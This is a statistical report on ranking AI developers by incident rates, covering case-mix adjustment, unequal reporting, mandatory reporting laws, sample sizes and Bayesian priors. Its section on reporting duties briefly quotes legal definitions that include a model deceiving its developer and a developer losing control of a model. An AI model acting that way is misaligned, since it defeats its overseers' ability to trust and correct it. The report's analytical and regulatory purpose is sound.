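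Autonomy is part of the case mix if a customer tells an agent to work unsupervised, but it is a safety decision if the developer made that the default. Anthropic rated how autonomously its systems worked on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code, its programming agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. An analyst who can't separate customers' choices from the developer's should report the comparison with and without adjusting for autonomy.

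### Developers that choose risky users

A developer that chooses to build a companion for lonely teenagers or a chatbot for people in crisis will probably have a high crude incident rate, even if it treats these users better than any rival would. Adjusting for this seems fair, just as it would be unfair to blame a hospital for admitting the sickest patients. But those patients were already ill and needed treatment somewhere, whereas some of the teenagers might never have become attached to a chatbot if nobody had sold them one.

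The right comparison depends on what these users would otherwise have done. If they would have used another chatbot, the adjusted rate shows whether they are better off with this one. If they would not have used a chatbot, all of the developer's incidents are additional, even if its adjusted rate is low. There may also be additional benefits. Some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

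A developer's safety policy can also affect which users it attracts. More than half the tokens of open-weight models on OpenRouter went to roleplay, and *State of AI* suggests that this is partly because their content filters are looser. If so, adjusting for roleplay would hide some of the effect of looser filters on incident rates. Likewise, hostile users may prefer a system because its safeguards are easy to defeat.

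An analyst should therefore publish the crude difference and split it into two parts. In the opening example, B's incident rates combined with A's mix would give 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5 incidents per million. Moving from B's mix to A's therefore raises the rate from 2.9 to 10.5, and A's safer handling lowers it to 8.4. A customer can focus on the reduction of 2.1, while a regulator may also ask A why it took on a mix that adds 7.6.

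### Risks that the data leave out

Case-mix adjustment can account only for measured risks. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a guide to comparing joint replacements, warns that researchers usually record only a few of the known risk factors, so some confounding will remain. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* describes the "case-mix adjustment fallacy", the mistake of concluding that any difference remaining after adjustment must reflect quality of care.

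The published usage data leave out many of the riskiest users. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, users who were not logged in, and banned accounts. *Who's in Charge?* screened out conversations with malicious intent, so neither study can show whether one developer has more hostile users than another.

A small share of high-risk conversations can greatly raise a developer's incident rate. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 Claude conversations. If these conversations carried 300 times the usual risk, they would about double a developer's incident rate. If another developer had 1 in 100 such conversations, its rate would about quadruple. The second developer would look twice as dangerous as the first even if both handled every type of user equally well.

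### When the same label means different things

Adjustment can also make a fair comparison unfair. This can happen when a risk factor is wrongly assumed to carry the same risk everywhere, which is called the "constant risk fallacy". *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* gives the example of diabetes being a stronger predictor of death in Glasgow than in Four Oaks, an English suburb. Adjusting for the average effect of diabetes would then set the expected number of deaths among Glasgow's diabetic patients too low and make its hospitals look worse than they are.

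The label "emotional support" could also cover different kinds of users on different products. On a general assistant it may mostly cover people who are nervous about an exam, while on a companion app it may cover people who have talked to one character every night for a year.

Inconsistent labelling, which distorts denominators, can distort the adjustment too. In another invented example, C and D have identical users and equally safe systems, with 300 incidents each in 100 million conversations. C labels 20 million conversations as health advice, and these produce 220 incidents. D's classifier also picks up 20 million harmless conversations about recipes and exercise:

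| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations labelled health | 20 million | 40 million |
| Incidents in these | 220 | 240 |
| Other conversations | 80 million | 60 million |
| Incidents in these | 80 | 60 |
| Crude rate per million | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Expected incidents, from pooled rates | 233 | 367 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.29 | 0.82 |

The crude rates are equal, as they should be, but after adjustment C looks 57% more dangerous than D. Direct standardisation would not help, since it would give 4.0 for C and 2.5 for D. A developer would also have a reason to label generously if it knew analysts would use its labels.

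Hospitals that record more diagnoses per patient make their patients look sicker in the same way. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* describes a graph in which hospitals that recorded about 2.5 codes per patient had mortality ratios 15 to 20 points higher than those that recorded about 6, on a scale where 100 is average. The points on the graph were widely scattered, and the ratio's producers denied that coding had a significant effect. The effect may be small for most hospitals. According to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, removing patients' other illnesses from the adjustment changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of hospital trusts.

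An analyst can check for the problem by adding a separate effect for each combination of developer and task. Large effects are a warning, but they do not show whether the labels differ or one developer is really worse at that task. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes large effects of this kind in English hospitals, and differences in coding and admission practices could explain them.

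Measurements that depend less on judgment can prevent some of these problems. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* uses blood tests and vital signs to predict hospital deaths, because two doctors might diagnose identical stroke patients differently but a laboratory would report the same blood values. For AI, developers could similarly use facts that a system logs automatically, such as whether an agent could run code or make payments. Conversation topics would still need a classifier, but an independent body could run the same one on every developer's conversations.

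### When developers have little in common

Direct standardisation requires every developer to have enough data on every kind of use. If B had only 100,000 emotional-support conversations, it would expect two incidents, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Its rate for that task would be 20 per million, give or take 14. At a weight of 0.3, this would add an uncertainty of about 4.2 to a standardised rate of 6.7.

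A group with no conversations has no rate to apply. Nicholl and colleagues give the example of a hospital that admits no children and has death rates 20% higher than another hospital's for both adults and the elderly. If the calculation skips children, the worse hospital gets a rate of 12 deaths per 100 admissions and the better one gets 15. Rescaling the remaining weights raises the worse hospital's rate to 16, which puts the two in the right order but understates the gap.

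Their remedy is to group patients by predicted risk instead of by age or diagnosis. The analyst estimates each patient's risk with a regression, sorts all patients into about ten risk bands, and averages each hospital's death rates across the bands, using the same weights for every hospital. Most hospitals have some patients in every band, even if they have none with a particular disease. For AI developers, this method would put a conversation about medicines in the same band as a programming task with the same predicted risk. This would make the comparison possible, but it would assume that a developer's record with code helps predict how it would handle questions about medicines.

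Regression relies on a similar assumption, but less visibly. If a developer has no emotional-support users, a model without separate developer-by-task effects implies that the developer's advantage or disadvantage in office work would carry over to emotional support. Comparing developers only on the tasks they share is safer, much as researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. For Anthropic and DeepSeek on OpenRouter, that would mean comparing mainly programming, which is only a small part of DeepSeek's use.

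## How does unequal reporting distort the comparison, and can a model correct it?

A developer with safer systems can have more recorded incidents than its rival if journalists and editors find out about a larger share of its failures. Adjusting for case mix does not fix this, because unrecorded incidents are missing from the count for every kind of use. The number of missing incidents is also hard to estimate, because there is no complete list to compare the records against.

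### From the event to the database entry

An incident passes through several stages before an analyst can count it. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and find out who built that system. Somebody then has to report it to the company, a regulator, a court or a journalist, and the account has to become public. Finally, a database editor (or the OECD's software) has to find the account and accept it as an incident.

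Detection depends on how closely the developer monitors its systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies monitor in layers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for what both missed. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which a monitor should catch more easily than harm to a user.

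A product's fame matters most at the press stage. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die, and news outlets around the world reported it. The same reply from an app with ten thousand users might never have reached a newspaper. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harms.

A developer that sells its model mainly to other companies tends to have fewer incidents attributed to it, because a news story about a faulty app usually names the app. Allmendinger and colleagues do not link such an incident to the developer of the general-purpose model inside the app.

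Editors also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. A developer that catches its failures just before they cause harm can therefore have many entries in the AI Incident Database but few under the OECD's definition.

The comparison also depends on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 entries for 2025, which covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 are composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and these presumably supply nearly all of the total. The number of recorded cases rose at least 5,000-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the researchers'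 own estimate of the true number rose by about two thirds.

Modest differences between developers at each reporting stage multiply. If one developer's incidents are 1.5 times as likely as another's to get through each of four stages, they are about 5.1 times as likely to reach the database (1.5⁴).

### Why the counts cannot separate danger from reporting

Let λ be a developer's true incident rate and p its reporting probability, the chance that an incident ends up in the data. The expected number of recorded incidents is then

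exposure × λ × p

If one developer has an incident rate of λ = 2 per unit of exposure and each incident has a probability p = 0.5 of being recorded, it will average one recorded incident per unit of exposure. So will a developer with λ = 5 and p = 0.2. You can't tell from the records alone that the second developer's incident rate is two and a half times as high.

The data do not identify the true incident rate λ and the reporting probability p separately, even from the spread of the counts. If the true incidents follow a Poisson distribution and each has the same independent chance of entering the database, the recorded incidents also follow a Poisson distribution. Under the same reporting conditions, if the true incidents follow a negative binomial distribution, so do the recorded ones, with the same dispersion parameter φ.

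The developer effect therefore contains both:

u = lasting difference in log λ + lasting difference in log p

If developers' true log rates and log reporting probabilities are unrelated, their variances add. Suppose their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. The variance of u is then 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, and only 26% of it reflects safety. For a developer whose recorded rate is reliably twice the typical one, the best guess for its true rate is 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.18 above typical on the log scale, or about 20% higher. Ordinary shrinkage would not make this correction, because it pulls an estimate toward the average only to the extent that chance or a passing event could explain the difference. The analyst can estimate the total variance of 0.34 from the counts, but needs other information to divide it between safety and reporting.

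Trends within a developer are safer to compare than levels, because a constant reporting probability cancels out, as a constant error in exposure does. But a growing developer usually becomes better known, so its reporting probability p may rise. If p is proportional to volume^0.3, the recorded within-developer slope is 0.3 higher than the true one, and a true slope of −0.2 appears as +0.1. Merged entries lower the recorded slope, since a fault that hits a thousand users may still produce only one entry. We cannot tell from the data which effect is larger for any particular developer.

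### Media records against mandatory ones

California is a rare place where news-based records can be checked against a fuller count. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report collisions within ten days and their autonomous miles every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these collisions with monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

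The two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late reporting, raised the correlation to 0.199 at most. The researchers also used each series on its own to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

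(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of the mismatch comes from small numbers. The database had at most four incidents a month and averaged about 0.6. Suppose collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each has the same 6% chance of entering the database. With m for the mean and V for the variance of the collisions, the expected correlation is

√(pV / (pV + (1 − p)m)) = √(1.5 / (1.5 + 9.4)) = 0.37

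So even steady reporting would give a weak correlation. With 85 months, the 95% interval around 0.123 runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, and its upper limit is just below 0.37. The two sources also cover somewhat different events, because the database includes Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Reporting probably did vary from month to month, but the test is weaker evidence of this than the kappa of 0.062 suggests.

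Database incidents per million autonomous miles showed no clear trend between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 a month (p = 0.274), but if the true rate were flat, chance would produce a slope at least this steep more than a quarter of the time. Abraham and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the incidents result from more driving rather than more danger. They may be right, but the data are also consistent with a constant rate.

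The comparison used totals for the whole industry, so it cannot show that the database ranks developers wrongly, but it does weaken the case for trusting such a ranking. If news-based records follow official ones so loosely in an industry where crashes are visible and reporters are interested, an analyst has little reason to assume that incidents at Google and at a small start-up whose users write in Indonesian are equally likely to be reported.

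### Naming the developer, and self-reporting

Once an incident is on record, coders can identify the system's provider more consistently than its deployer. In the merged collection of 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues built, Claude Opus 5.5 read every incident and the articles it cites, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of them. Across three runs, the kappa between the two models was 0.86 to 0.92 for the provider and 0.66 to 0.84 for the deployer. On 100 incidents, Opus and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 across all labels.

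The agreement on provider is encouraging because comparing developers depends on that label. But it shows only that the two models took the same name from the same articles. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes, and no coder can recover a name that the articles leave out.

The study also found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents, or 33 of the 1,901 that the researchers could match to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This figure includes only reports made in those filings, so a failure that a company described only on its blog would not count. OpenAI, second in the full collection, and Anthropic are missing from the matched set because they had not been filing with the commission. The figure shows that securities filings are a poor source of incidents, but it does not give any developer's reporting probability.

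### Estimating what nobody recorded

Capture-recapture is a method from ecology that estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Suppose one source has 60 of a developer's incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. The first source caught 12 of the second's 40, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200, which is the same as

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

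The two sources together contain 88 different incidents, so 112 would be missing from both. The standard error is large, about 43, because the estimate depends on an overlap of just 12 incidents.

The calculation assumes that an incident in one source is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Two databases that both draw on the news violate this badly. Suppose the developer really had 360 incidents, 60 of them famous and 300 obscure:

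| | Famous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| In the first source | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| In the second source | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| In both | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The two sources again list 60 and 40 incidents, with 12 in both, so the estimate is still 200, a little over half the true total. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals, 60 and 300. But separating the groups requires a measure of fame, and the estimate of 300 is close to worthless because it is based on only two shared incidents. A third source would help if it drew on something other than news, such as insurance claims or court records. The estimate would still leave out incidents that no source could pick up.

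Matching errors bias the result in the other direction. If the analyst fails to recognise one of the 12 shared incidents as the same event, the estimate rises from 200 to 218.

Unequal reporting distorts comparisons little when nearly all incidents are reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine industries and cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and US commercial aircraft are reported. Most of these reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. If every airline reported at least 90% of its collisions, unequal reporting could change the ratio of two airlines' collision rates by at most about 11%.

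An audit measures the reporting probability, p, more directly. Suppose an independent reviewer reads a random 200,000 of a developer's 20 million conversations and finds 20 incidents. That implies about 2,000 incidents in total, so if the databases contain 100 of them, p is 5%. Because the count of 20 is subject to chance, this estimate is uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, however, the reviewer would have to read 20 million to find 20 cases. A classifier can narrow the search, provided the reviewer also samples conversations the classifier doesn't flag and uses the same classifier for every developer. Some harms never appear in the logs, for example when a user acts on bad advice a week later.

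### Modelling attention and delay

If analysts can measure what drives reporting, they can include it in the regression. Abraham and colleagues included Google searches for "deepfake" in a negative binomial model of deepfake incidents. To compare developers, the natural measure would be the number of news articles about each one.

A developer with a high true incident rate attracts news coverage of its failures, and adjusting for that coverage would wrongly attribute the high rate to heavier reporting. Counting only coverage of unrelated matters, such as earnings, avoids part of this problem. But a developer's fame would still be correlated with its size, so the model could hardly separate the effect of fame on reporting from the effect of deployment volume on the true incident rate.

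Late reporting is easier to correct. The self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied were reported after 170 days on average, while half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 were reported within a day. An analyst can use older incidents to estimate what share of reports usually arrives within a given time, then scale up the recent counts. Suppose developer A has 30 incidents for the latest quarter and developer B has 36. If 60% of A's reports and 90% of B's usually arrive this early, the corrected counts are 50 for A and 40 for B, so A has the higher count after correction.

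This correction covers only incidents that somebody reports eventually. For the rest the delay is infinite, and older records contain no trace of them.

### Severe harms and bounds

Comparing only harms that are hard to hide reduces unequal reporting. A fatal car crash leaves a police report no matter who built the car. A chatbot's part in a death is much easier to miss, since it may be discovered only if the family reads the conversations. The restriction also makes the estimated rates less precise. If 9 of a developer's 400 recorded incidents were deaths, counting only deaths would raise the standard deviation of its log rate due to chance from 0.05 to 0.33.

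Counts of severe harms can also help estimate how completely developers report minor ones. Suppose two developers each have 10 recorded deaths, but one has 200 recorded minor incidents and the other has 50. The second developer may report its minor incidents only a quarter as often, or it may be better at preventing them. We can infer underreporting from these counts only if both developers have the same true ratio of minor to severe harms, and I know of no evidence that AI developers do.

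Bounds give up on estimating p and ask how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result. If one developer's reporting probability is at most k times the other's, in either direction, then

recorded ratio / k ≤ true ratio ≤ recorded ratio × k

Suppose developer A has 60 recorded incidents and developer B has 20 at equal exposure. If their reporting rates differ by at most a factor of k = 2, A's true incident rate is between 1.5 and 6 times B's, so A has the higher rate. With k = 4, the range is 0.75 to 12, and either developer could have the higher rate.

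Chance and exposure errors further reduce the reporting gap needed to explain the recorded difference. The 95% interval for the recorded ratio of 3 starts at 1.8, so a reporting gap of 1.8 would make the data compatible with equal safety. If the developers' exposure figures are as uncertain as those for chatbots, where exposure errors alone could put the ratio off by a factor of 1.8, a gap of about 1.4 would be enough. Small differences at each stage of reporting can easily multiply to a gap of that size, so few comparisons of chatbot developers would still show a difference in safety.

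Even when reporting is unequal, a bound can sometimes show which developer had more incidents. If the recorded incidents are genuine, the true number is at least as high as the recorded number. If an audit established that B had no more than 50 incidents, A's 60 recorded incidents would be enough to show that A had more, however many A left unreported.

### What drug safety does about publicity

Drug regulators have worked with voluntary reports for decades, usually without knowing how many people took a drug or what share of its side effects were reported. DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson method needs neither figure, because it tests only whether a drug's mix of side effects is unusual. Suppose an AI incident database has 2,000 entries, of which 100 concern self-harm. A developer with 200 of the entries would be expected to have 10 about self-harm. If it has 30, its ratio of observed to expected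 entries is 3.

The method then shrinks the ratio, which matters when the numbers are tiny. Two reports where 0.1 were expected give a raw ratio of 20. With a gamma distribution whose s and r are both 2, the shrunk ratio is (2 + 2) / (0.1 + 2) = 1.9. (DuMouchel's own version uses a mixture of two gamma distributions, so that a few very high ratios can stay high.)

This ratio is useful because a developer's general fame mostly cancels out. If reporters covered this developer twice as closely for every kind of harm, it would have 400 entries, 60 of them about self-harm, and its ratio would fall only from 3 to 2.5.

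Publicity about a single harm does not cancel out. When a warning about a drug makes the news, doctors and patients report side effects they would not otherwise have reported. Drug-safety researchers call this stimulated reporting. A lawsuit over one suicide could likewise prompt other families to look through old conversations. If this tripled the developer's self-harm entries from 30 to 90, its ratio would rise to 4.5 with no change in its systems. The extra entries would also raise the number expected of every developer, so the others would appear to improve, with their combined ratio falling from 0.78 to 0.50.

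Drug regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, then look for the side effect in data with known denominators, such as insurers' health records. An AI regulator could similarly use the incident databases to choose which harms to audit first. Comparing entries from before and after the publicity would show whether the signal predated it.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

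Mandatory reporting could in principle equalise reporting probabilities. The current laws cover too little for that:

| Law | In force | Who reports | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly from 2 December 2027, some in 2028 | Mainly providers | 2, 10 or 15 days | No duty to publish |
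| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Yearly report on AI safety |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Anonymised yearly summary by 2029 |

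In July 2026, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act called the Digital Omnibus moved most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The article on incident reports is outside the chapter that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as postponed. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed chapter defines them, so the duty to report probably doesn't apply to any system yet.

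Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their 2025 start date. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that signed the Code of Practice must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's role, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

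The American laws cover very few events. All three states use California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote. It includes deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot encouraging one suicide would not normally qualify, and neither would most events in the public databases. Most developers' yearly counts will probably be zero, and no statistical model can rank developers using counts of zero.

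The $500 million revenue threshold in these laws determines which developers count as "large" and have further obligations, but it does not limit the duty to report incidents in California or Illinois. In Illinois, the further obligations include a yearly independent audit from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with the law's safety-framework and transparency rules, but not to search for incidents that the developer missed.

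Mandatory reports also depend on detection. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Illinois's 72-hour period starts when the developer learns enough to believe one has occurred. A developer that monitors less will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

None of the three states asks for exposure in an incident report. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York, and the Illinois form also has them. The European Code doesn't include usage figures in its list of contents either. By contrast, California's rules for self-driving cars require companies to report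 both collisions and miles driven.

California and Illinois also exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, but it will be anonymised, so readers will not learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider incident reporting, but this is not yet law.

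Secrecy can encourage reporting. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people report less when a report can lead to a fine. A public ranking of developers would itself be a penalty and could make the underlying reports less complete. The state agencies will see the developers' names, however, so they could compare developers without publishing the result. To calculate rates, they would first have to ask for usage figures.

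## How many incidents and developers does a reliable ranking need?

Even if every developer reported every incident and published exact usage figures, chance would limit how finely anyone could rank them. Each log rate has a chance variance of about 1 divided by its count, so the log of the ratio between two developers' rates has a standard error of

√(1/y₁ + 1/y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are their incident counts. Exposure does not appear in the formula, so ten incidents in a billion conversations give no more precise a comparison than ten in a million.

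A conventional test reports a difference when the log ratio is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true log ratio has to be 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. If one developer's rate is 1.5 times the other's, the log ratio is 0.405, so the standard error must be 0.405 / 2.80 = 0.145. At equal exposure, with y incidents at the safer developer and 1.5y at the other,

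1/y + 1/(1.5y) = 0.145²

which gives y ≈ 80. The same calculation for other ratios gives:

| True ratio of rates | Incidents at the safer developer | Incidents at the other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 26 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 120 |
| 1.2 | 430 | 520 |
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 1,815 |

Facebook led the older Surfshark chart with 48 incidents, so no two companies on it had enough to reliably reveal a ratio of 1.5.

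Differences detected with smaller counts are also more exaggerated. With 10 and 15 expected incidents, the test would detect the true ratio of 1.5 only 17% of the time. The recorded ratio would have to exceed about 2.2 to be detected, so every detected ratio would overstate the true ratio by roughly half or more.

More data on a large developer cannot make up for a small developer's low incident count. Even if the large developer's rate were known exactly, detecting a rate ratio of 1.5 between the two would still require about 48 incidents at the small developer.

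These figures assume that incident counts vary only by Poisson chance. If each developer's underlying rate also varies from quarter to quarter, with a variance of 0.16 on the log scale, eight quarters of data add 2 × 0.16 / 8 = 0.04 to the squared standard error. With 80 and 120 incidents, power then drops from 80% to 38%. Even with unlimited incidents, power would reach only 53% in eight quarters, and reaching 80% would take about four years of data.

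### A record with no incidents

If a developer's true rate is λ, the probability of no incidents in E units of exposure is e^(−λE). This falls to 5% when λE is about 3. A clean record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

3 / exposure

Under the rule of three, if a developer has had no incidents in n hours, the 95% upper limit on its incident rate is about 3/n. Suppose a start-up's agents have worked 200,000 hours without an incident, and the industry average is 5 per million hours. The start-up's rate could be as high as 15 per million, three times the average. It would need 600,000 hours without an incident to show that its rate was below average, and 1.2 million to show that it was below half the average. If only a tenth of incidents are recorded, it would need ten times as many hours in each case.

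A record of no deaths can mean little when a hospital performs few operations. *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2010) found that 403 of the 428 American hospitals ranked best for pancreatic surgery had no deaths among their Medicare patients. But the median hospital had performed only three of these operations in two years. At a death rate of 9%, about three in four hospitals would have no deaths in three operations. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the death rate for pancreatic cancer surgery was 11.2% at "zero-mortality" hospitals and 8.7% elsewhere.

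### One fault, many incidents

When many companies build the same model into their products, a single flaw in the model can cause an incident at each company. These incidents are not independent, so their number does not follow a Poisson distribution.

Suppose a developer has an average of 60 unrelated incidents a year. It also has an average of one serious fault a year, and each fault causes 40 incidents among the companies that use its model. The expected total is 100. If the faults themselves follow a Poisson distribution, the variance is

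60 × 1² + 1 × 40² = 1,660

The standard deviation is therefore 41, compared with 10 for a Poisson count of 100. Relative to its size, this count is about as uncertain as a Poisson count of six.

About 37% of years would have no serious fault, and about 18% would have two. The developer could easily go from 60 incidents one year to 140 the next without becoming less safe. In a Poisson test, this difference would be more than five standard errors.

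An analyst can avoid the problem by counting faults instead of incidents, which would give 60 and 62 for the two years. This count leaves out how much harm each fault did, so the analyst should model the number of incidents per fault separately. A developer that has few faults but lets each one cause many incidents would look good on the first measure and bad on the second.

Counting causes requires investigating them, and press reports seldom include that investigation. A rougher solution is to treat incidents of the same type, from the same model and month, as one group. A developer-by-period effect also accounts for some of the clustering, but its normal distribution fits badly when most quarters have few incidents and one has very many.

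### Why the number of developers matters

Comparing two particular developers requires only their own incidents, but estimating how much developers differ in general, or whether large ones are safer, requires many developers.

Suppose an analyst knows eight developers' incident rates exactly, and their log rates have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the analyst treats the eight as a sample of possible developers, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across all possible developers runs from 0.33 to 1.02. With the same sample standard deviation, the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.23 for six developers and from 0.42 to 0.62 for 50. More incidents cannot narrow these intervals, because the rates are already known exactly.

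This uncertainty affects shrinkage most for small developers. For a developer with four incidents, the weight on its own record would be 0.30 at the lower end of the interval for eight developers and 0.81 at the upper end. If its raw rate were twice the average, its shrunk rate would be between 23% and 75% above average. For a developer with 400 incidents, the weight would be at least 0.98 at both ends.

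The between-developer volume slope is equally hard to estimate. Suppose that the eight developers' log volumes have a standard deviation of 1.5, so a typical large developer has about 20 times the volume of a typical small one. Suppose too that a standard deviation of 0.5 in their log rates remains after accounting for volume. The slope's standard error is then

0.5 / (1.5 × √7) = 0.13

and its 95% interval extends about 0.31 in each direction. A slope estimated at −0.3 would be compatible with a 34% lower rate for each doubling of size, or with no difference at all.

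The effects of safety practices are even harder to estimate. If outside audits cut incident rates by 20% and half of the developers had them, a study would need about 160 developers to detect the effect with 80% power. Having few developers is less of a problem for estimating the within-developer volume slope, because each quarter in which developers grow at different rates adds information.

### Choosing a prior

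Bayesian models combine the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the data are considered. With few developers, the prior for the standard deviation of the developer effects can determine much of the result.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, demonstrated this using data from eight schools' coaching programmes for an American college entrance test. A uniform prior, which treats all values of the standard deviation as equally plausible, gave reasonable results. The inverse-gamma prior, a popular alternative intended to be uninformative, concentrated estimates of the standard deviation near zero and shrank the schools' results too strongly.

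When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the uniform prior failed as well. It left a long tail of impossibly large values, which would cause too little shrinkage. A half-Cauchy prior worked better. Its density is proportional to

1 / (σ² + A²)

where σ is the standard deviation and A is a scale that the analyst chooses. It falls slowly enough that strong data can override it. Gelman recommends the uniform prior as a starting point for five or more groups, and a prior of the half-Cauchy type for fewer, with A set somewhat higher than the expected standard deviation.

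Later work mostly supports this advice. Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default prior. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, gave less bias in most settings, although inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

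For AI developers, A = 1 would be a cautious choice. It puts half of the prior probability on standard deviations below 1. With a standard deviation of 1, a developer one standard deviation above the typical rate has 2.7 times that rate. An analyst should also refit the model with A = 0.5 and A = 2 to see whether any developer's place in the ranking changes, which would mean that its place depends on the prior.

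### Using products as units

Analysts can get more units by modelling products or model versions within developers. Eight developers with five products each provide 40 records, but records from the same developer resemble one another. If the log rates of two products from the same developer have a correlation of ρ, then n products, with k per developer, are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones when estimating an average or the effect of a company-wide practice. With ρ = 0.5, the 40 products are worth 40 / 3 ≈ 13. Successive versions of one model are probably more alike than that, and with ρ = 0.9 the 40 records would be worth fewer than nine.

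The model should therefore include an effect for each product as well as one for each developer. The extra records help estimate how much products vary within a developer, but the variance between developers is still estimated from only eight of them.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured rates that reflects real differences:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

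It runs from 0 to 1, and it is also the weight that shrinkage puts on a developer's own record. Dimick and colleagues calculated it for three operations on Medicare patients in 2003–2004:

| Operation | Average cases per hospital | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary bypass | 267 | 0.44 |
| Repair of an aortic aneurysm | 33 | 0.30 |
| Pancreatic surgery | 6 | 0.25 |

For bypass surgery, reliability was 0.08 at a hospital with 19 cases, 0.45 at one with 198 and 0.75 at one with 781. Only about a tenth of hospitals reached 0.7, a common threshold for acceptable reliability.

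Dimick and colleagues then tested whether adjusting for reliability improved forecasts. For pancreatic surgery, the fifth of hospitals with the lowest unadjusted death rates had a death rate of 7.6% over the next two years, compared with 2.7% for the fifth with the lowest adjusted rates. For aneurysm repair, the corresponding figures were 4.0% and 3.2%. The adjustment made little difference for bypass surgery, where most hospitals had many cases. Part of the improvement for pancreatic surgery may come from volume, because a hospital needed many cases to stay in the best group after adjustment, and busy hospitals may have been safer for other reasons.

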